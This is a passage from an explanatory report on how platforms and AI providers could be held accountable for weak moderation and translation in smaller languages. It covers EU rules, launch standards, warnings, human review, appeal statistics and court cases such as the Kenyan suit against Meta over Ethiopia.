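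A provider that runs its own tests can technically comply while choosing easy posts or publishing only the kind of error that makes it look good. Rules that fix the measures in advance also become outdated. Davy notes that data scientists often revise their measures as they find flaws, but the DSA writes its list into law. That list closely resembles the measures companies were already publishing voluntarily when the European Commission consulted them in 2020. An outside tester with the right to choose the posts and revise the method would avoid most of these problems, and would cost roughly $41,000 per language based on the earlier estimate for hate speech.

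At a summit in India in February 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to the consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). One of the two commitments is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* reports.

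The commitment is not binding, and Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that it could become a "box-checking exercise". A company could translate an English test into forty languages and claim to have kept its promise. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a translated health test might not cover what an Indian patient needs to know. Bhatia and colleagues prefer tests like Samiksha, which Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, built with Indian community health workers. The health workers could tell the developers which terms patients use and how long an answer should be. Bhatia and colleagues also want companies to publish their results periodically, so outsiders can see whether results in a weak language improve.

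### A minimum standard before launch

Under a launch standard, a provider would test a feature in each language and release it only where it passed. Meta's promise to deploy AI only where it beats current methods is a partial launch standard, though it sets no minimum quality. Much depends on the pass mark. Sabadin and colleagues scored five moderation systems in eleven languages on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and their results can be used to compare three options.

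If software had to match individual native speakers, only four of the 55 combinations of system and language would pass, none of them in English. Sabadin and colleagues use this standard to diagnose weaknesses and do not propose it as a condition for launch. If software only had to do as well as it does in English, the toxicity classifier would pass in every language, because it did worst in English, scoring barely above chance. A fixed pass mark of 0.75 would work better on this evidence. The two larger guard models would pass in nine languages and fail in Arabic and romanised Hindi, while the other three systems would fail everywhere. But a fixed mark is somewhat arbitrary, and it is unfair where a language's test happens to be harder.

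Small tests make it easier for a provider to pass with a tool that breaks the rule. If the rule allows an error rate of up to 10%, a tool that is wrong 20% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of passing a test of 20 posts. If the provider may try three times with new posts and report only the best result, the chance rises to about half. The same tool would almost never pass a test of 200 posts. A provider could also test only formal Arabic and report the result as covering all Arabic, or avoid the rule by calling the feature a trial version.

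Switching off software that fails the test can also do harm in moderation. Without its Arabic software, a platform would remove fewer harmless posts, but it would leave up more abuse unless people took over. A launch standard for moderation therefore needs to come with a duty to provide human moderators. Those who would match effort to risk would accept this duty more readily for Arabic than for a language with few users.

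### Telling users how well a feature works

Warnings are the least demanding measure. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) propose in *Content Moderation in the Global South* that platforms tell users whether a person or software moderated a post, whether the software was trained on the post's language, which rule the post broke and how to appeal. Their study for the Center for Democracy & Technology covers Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua, and draws on interviews, group discussions and a survey of 562 frequent social media users.

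A provider can formally comply by putting the same sentence, such as "AI can make mistakes", under every answer in every language. A Somali reader can't learn from it how reliable the answers are in Somali. A useful warning would give a figure, for example that translators found errors that could affect care in nine out of ten Somali passages. A person would also have to translate the warning into Somali.

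Warnings about weak moderation can also help abusers. Some Quechua speakers told Elswah and colleagues that they write things in Quechua that a platform would probably remove in Spanish. Much of this may be legitimate speech, but people who want to post threats could use the same information. Published error rates could help them too, though abusers can often find weaknesses by trial and error.

### Withholding a weak feature or offering it with a warning

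The hardest choice in this area arises when a translation tool or an assistant works badly in a language and will not work well for several years. The provider can withhold it from speakers of that language or offer it with an honest warning.

One reason to withhold a feature is that a warning alerts readers to possible errors but doesn't identify them. A parent warned that the Somali instructions may contain errors still has to decide how much medicine to give that night. People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day. Once a free tool exists, a hospital has less reason to pay an interpreter, and the provider has less reason to improve a feature it already counts as available. Over time, speakers of small languages could be left permanently with trial versions of products that have been tested in large languages.

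The case for offering the feature is that people often have nothing better, and withholding it doesn't stop them from using something worse. A family may turn to another company's chatbot, which will usually attempt an answer in a language nobody has tested it in. A strict rule would be hardest to meet for languages with little data, because proving that a feature works takes labelled examples. It would also let a company or regulator decide for adults who may prefer a rough translation and know its limits. Supporters of community control would object to that as much as to a launch without consent.

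Whether a hospital should offer unreviewed translations can depend on how people respond to a warning, as an invented example shows. A hospital gives unreviewed translations to 1,000 families who cannot read English. The translation gives 600 of them useful information, gives 100 a dangerous instruction, and makes no difference to the other 300. A dangerous instruction does ten times as much harm as a useful translation does good. Without a warning, the harm (100 × 10 = 1,000) outweighs the benefit (600), so the hospital should withhold the translations. If a warning leads half of the 100 families to check with a nurse, the harm falls to 500 and offering the translations becomes better. But if the warning also leads a fifth of the 600 to ignore a useful translation, the benefit falls to 480 and withholding is slightly better again. Researchers could measure these responses for a real leaflet,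 and providers that want to rely on warnings should be required to do so.

The example covers only people who read the output themselves. A warning does not protect an asylum seeker whose statement an official reads in translation, or the target of a threat that a classifier missed. In those cases someone else acts on the error, so protection has to come from a person who reads the original.

On balance, it seems right to offer a weak feature with a specific warning when readers can decide for themselves how far to trust it and no better help is available. Where a qualified person is available, or where officials act on the output, the provider should withhold the feature or have a qualified person check the output. An institution could get around this rule by cutting its interpreters and then saying that none are available. A time limit would reduce the risk of a weak feature staying on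 trial indefinitely. After a year, for example, the provider would have to publish new error rates and, if they had not improved, withdraw the feature unless groups representing the language's speakers asked to keep it.

### Reviewers who can read the posts

A human fallback means that a person who reads the language makes or checks decisions that could affect someone's health, liberty or safety. The US rule already requires this for translations of critical health documents. For moderation, Sabadin and colleagues want platforms to send uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them. That works only if the software correctly flags uncertain cases, and the decision models that Du and colleagues tested tended to be overconfident in languages other than English. Platforms would therefore also have to send reviewers some cases that the software did not flag.

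Some existing fallbacks provide human review in name only. A representative of one social media company told Elswah and colleagues that it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Moderators often received posts in dialects other than their own, and some reviewed English posts from around the world because they had a basic grasp of English. In each case, the company could truthfully say that a person had checked the post. A meaningful rule would require a reviewer who knows that variety of the language, reads the original and has the time and authority to overrule the software.

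Lien and Vishwanath suggest that Facebook show a flagged post to randomly chosen speakers of its language, ask them a multiple-choice question about it, and use their answers to inform the final decision. This would be cheap, and speakers of the language would catch insults lost in machine translation. But a random group of speakers may tolerate abuse of a minority, and users would see disturbing posts without pay or support.

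Paid reviewers need better conditions too. Elswah and colleagues found that moderators for languages other than English are often overworked and underpaid, and typically get only two weeks of training. The researchers want companies to judge moderators more by accuracy than by the number of posts they clear. Poor working conditions also affect moderation software, because it learns from moderators' decisions, including the mistakes they make when tired.

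These conditions are harder to change from outside because few companies do the outsourced work. Four contractors dominated moderation in the languages that Elswah and colleagues studied, and one of them, Teleperformance, has since bought another, Majorel. The Tanzanian platform JamiiForums instead assigns moderators to posts in their native language. Its users were largely satisfied, but it is unclear whether the method would work on a platform the size of Facebook.

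Local researchers have already built many of the missing tools, often with students and friends labelling the data, yet few companies seem to use them. A company could satisfy a duty to fund such work by sponsoring a dataset it never uses. It would be harder to evade a duty to pay researchers properly and report which of its models or tests used the results.

### Audits and access to data

Outsiders can test an AI assistant by asking it questions, but they need a platform's cooperation to learn which posts its software removed or missed. Article 40 of the DSA lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms. Davy sees it as a possible way to get companies' internal precision and recall figures. Civil society groups have also asked platforms to publish evidence whenever they claim their moderation works.

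A platform could technically grant access by handing over records that don't state the language of each post. Researchers would then have to identify the languages themselves, with software that often fails on dialects and mixed text. Requests should therefore ask for the original text and a random sample from each language. An audit is similarly weak if the auditor accepts the company's own sample or has nobody who reads the language. The DSA also grants access for studying risks in the EU, which leaves out most people who speak Swahili or Tamil.

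AI companies can also limit outside testing by choosing which researchers get access, as Bhatia and colleagues note some do. They want companies to promise not to punish or sue people who test models in good faith, as many software companies do for security researchers. Such a promise would help testers in countries where no regulator can demand access for them.

### Appeals in Europe

The DSA lets people in the EU take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and is free for users. It asks the platform for the disputed post and decides whether the platform followed its own rules. Its rulings are not binding. The centre began with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, and platforms pay a fee for each decision, according to the centre's *Transparency Report*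 (2025) on its first ten months.

In its second report, for April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe counted more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible. It made 10,285 decisions, 7,378 (72%) of them by default in the user's favour because the platform had not sent it the post. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 and disagreed with the platform in 59%. It overturned 70% of 1,433 platform decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, with rates from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok.

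The 70% is not an error rate, because people chose which posts to dispute. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the disputes that the centre reviewed, and they had good reason to choose clear violations. The centre does not publish results by language, but these groups' cases give some indication of them.

| Group | Main subject of its disputes | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| digiQ (Slovakia) | Hate speech in Slovak | 84% |
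| Never Again (Poland) | Hate speech in Polish, often spread by politicians and public figures | 64% |
| MDI Global (Belgium) | Ethnic hatred in Balkan diaspora communities | 67% |

The difference between Slovak and Polish could mean that platforms miss more obvious hate in Slovak, but it could also come from the choice of cases. Posts that politicians spread may be harder to judge than open slurs. Staffing does not obviously explain the difference, since Meta had more reviewers per Facebook user for Slovak than for Polish. The cases do show that platforms left up hundreds of reported posts in smaller European languages that, in the centre's view, broke the platforms' own rules.

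Compliance has been poor. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out, around 1% of the roughly 700 reviewed cases in which it ruled against them. Known compliance was higher in the first ten months, at about 9% of some 1,200 rulings against platforms, most of them made by default. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Meta carried out around 100 decisions in that period, about half of those against it to which it replied, and TikTok carried out half of 20.

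A platform can also take part in an appeal but prevent a proper review by withholding the disputed content. Meta supplied that content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes sent only the text of the user's profile, which did not help reviewers judge the suspension. Users then won by default, often with no practical result. Binding decisions, or a fine for each post not supplied, would discourage platforms from withholding content.

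Language also affects who can appeal. The centre accepts posts in most languages spoken in the EU, but its forms are available only in Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish. Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia were among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person, although most people there have a first language that is not on this list. Some people therefore appeal without a form in their first language, but those who do are probably more likely to know English or have help from a campaign group.

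Meta's Oversight Board can issue binding decisions on individual posts, but Lien and Vishwanath report that in 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and decided 53 cases, or about one for every 7,500 appeals. With so few decisions, the Board can set an example for moderating posts in a language but cannot correct ordinary mistakes.

### The Kenyan case over Ethiopia

Courts can order changes that an appeals body can only recommend. In December 2022 two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional research organisation, filed a petition against Meta in Kenya's High Court. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022. Gathimba (2026) reports in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Facebook posts identified Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan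 and linked him to the region's main political party. Three weeks after the first post inciting people against him, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. Tekle, who works for Amnesty International, says that false accusations on Facebook have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia.

According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, the petitioners want Facebook to stop hateful posts from going viral and to employ enough moderators with the necessary language skills and cultural knowledge. They also want a fund for victims, which Nothias puts at 1.6 billion without naming a currency and allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta* puts at $2.4 billion.

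In April 2025 the High Court ruled that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction because Facebook's moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners filed their claim. Meta had argued that it is not registered in Kenya and that its terms of service send disputes to American courts. Amnesty International USA, whose parent organisation has joined the case as an interested party, reports that the judge referred the case to the Chief Justice to appoint the larger panel that Kenya's constitution requires for such questions, and that Meta asked for permission to appeal. The parties were due back in court on 12 November 2026, when Meta would oppose the petitioners' request to add new evidence. The court has not yet ruled on whether Meta violated anyone's rights.

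If the petitioners win, the court could order Meta to employ moderators for particular languages. Supporters of allocating effort by risk would dislike such an order because it would override the company's own ranking of risks. But the claim is as much about amplification as about language. In an opinion piece critical of Meta, Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing inciting posts because removals could reduce engagement. If so, hiring more reviewers who read the language would not have been enough by itself. Meta could also pay damages or hire a few moderators without changing how it ranks posts.

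Basing jurisdiction on the moderation centre could also discourage companies from employing moderators in countries where people might sue. In January 2023 Meta decided to close the Nairobi centre, run by the contractor Sama, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. The moderators have brought two claims of their own, one over working conditions and one over the dismissals. In the dismissals case, a Kenyan court ordered Facebook to provide medical and psychological care, and mediation failed. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both claims to proceed. The labour court had based its jurisdiction partly on Meta's products and advertising revenue in Kenya. If other courts adopt that reasoning, a company could not avoid claims simply by moving its moderators abroad.

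### Three cases

The most accountability tools apply to Maltese on a large platform. Facebook must publish accuracy figures for it, and users in Malta can appeal in English, the country's other official language. Yet Meta reported a single Maltese reviewer and a higher overturn rate than for any other EU language. An independent test would show whether the software is poor or users are simply good at appealing. If the software is poor, the most useful next step would be to set a minimum number of reviewers. Five full-time reviewers may have little to do in so small a language, so part-time reviewers on call would be a reasonable compromise between protecting all languages equally and matching effort to risk.

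Most instruments depend on test results, so they would not work for a dialect with no test set, such as a small variety of Quechua. A published figure for "Quechua" would hide the lack of testing in that variety, and a launch standard would either block every feature or, if untested varieties were exempt, block none. Sabadin and colleagues advise platforms not to assume that nothing harmful happened when a system flags nothing in a barely supported language. Paid local work has to come first. Native speakers could write 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences much faster than they could find 200 hateful posts in a random sample, though good results on such sentences would not prove that the software works on real posts. Until then, providers would need to warn users that nobody has tested the feature in that variety, and have people review serious reports.

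Outside pressure is hardest to apply for Amharic in Ethiopia. Tens of millions of people speak the language, but those who sued over the war did so in Kenya. Giving Ethiopia's government more power over platforms would be dangerous, because decades of repression have stifled the country's media. Voluntary channels have a poor record. Ethiopian members of Meta's trusted partner programme, which lets local groups report dangerous posts, complained that the company was complacent about their reports. One recalled Meta staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth".

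Courts can sometimes hold providers to account where the regulator is weak. In Nigeria, a Lagos judge ordered Meta to pay $100,000 and gave it eight weeks to comply with a ruling on profiling users for advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). The sum is tiny for Meta, so the order to change its practice matters more. That case was about privacy, and a similar order on moderation would need proof of how often the software fails, which the platform holds.

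Researchers can test AI assistants in Amharic without anyone's permission, as long as companies do not block or sue them. To test Facebook's moderation, they need live posts and removal records. A European regulator could request these where Amharic speakers in the EU are at risk, and the results would probably give some indication of how the same software performs in Ethiopia. Meta could also let independent Amharic speakers check a random sample of posts and removals and publish what they find, without waiting for a court or regulator.
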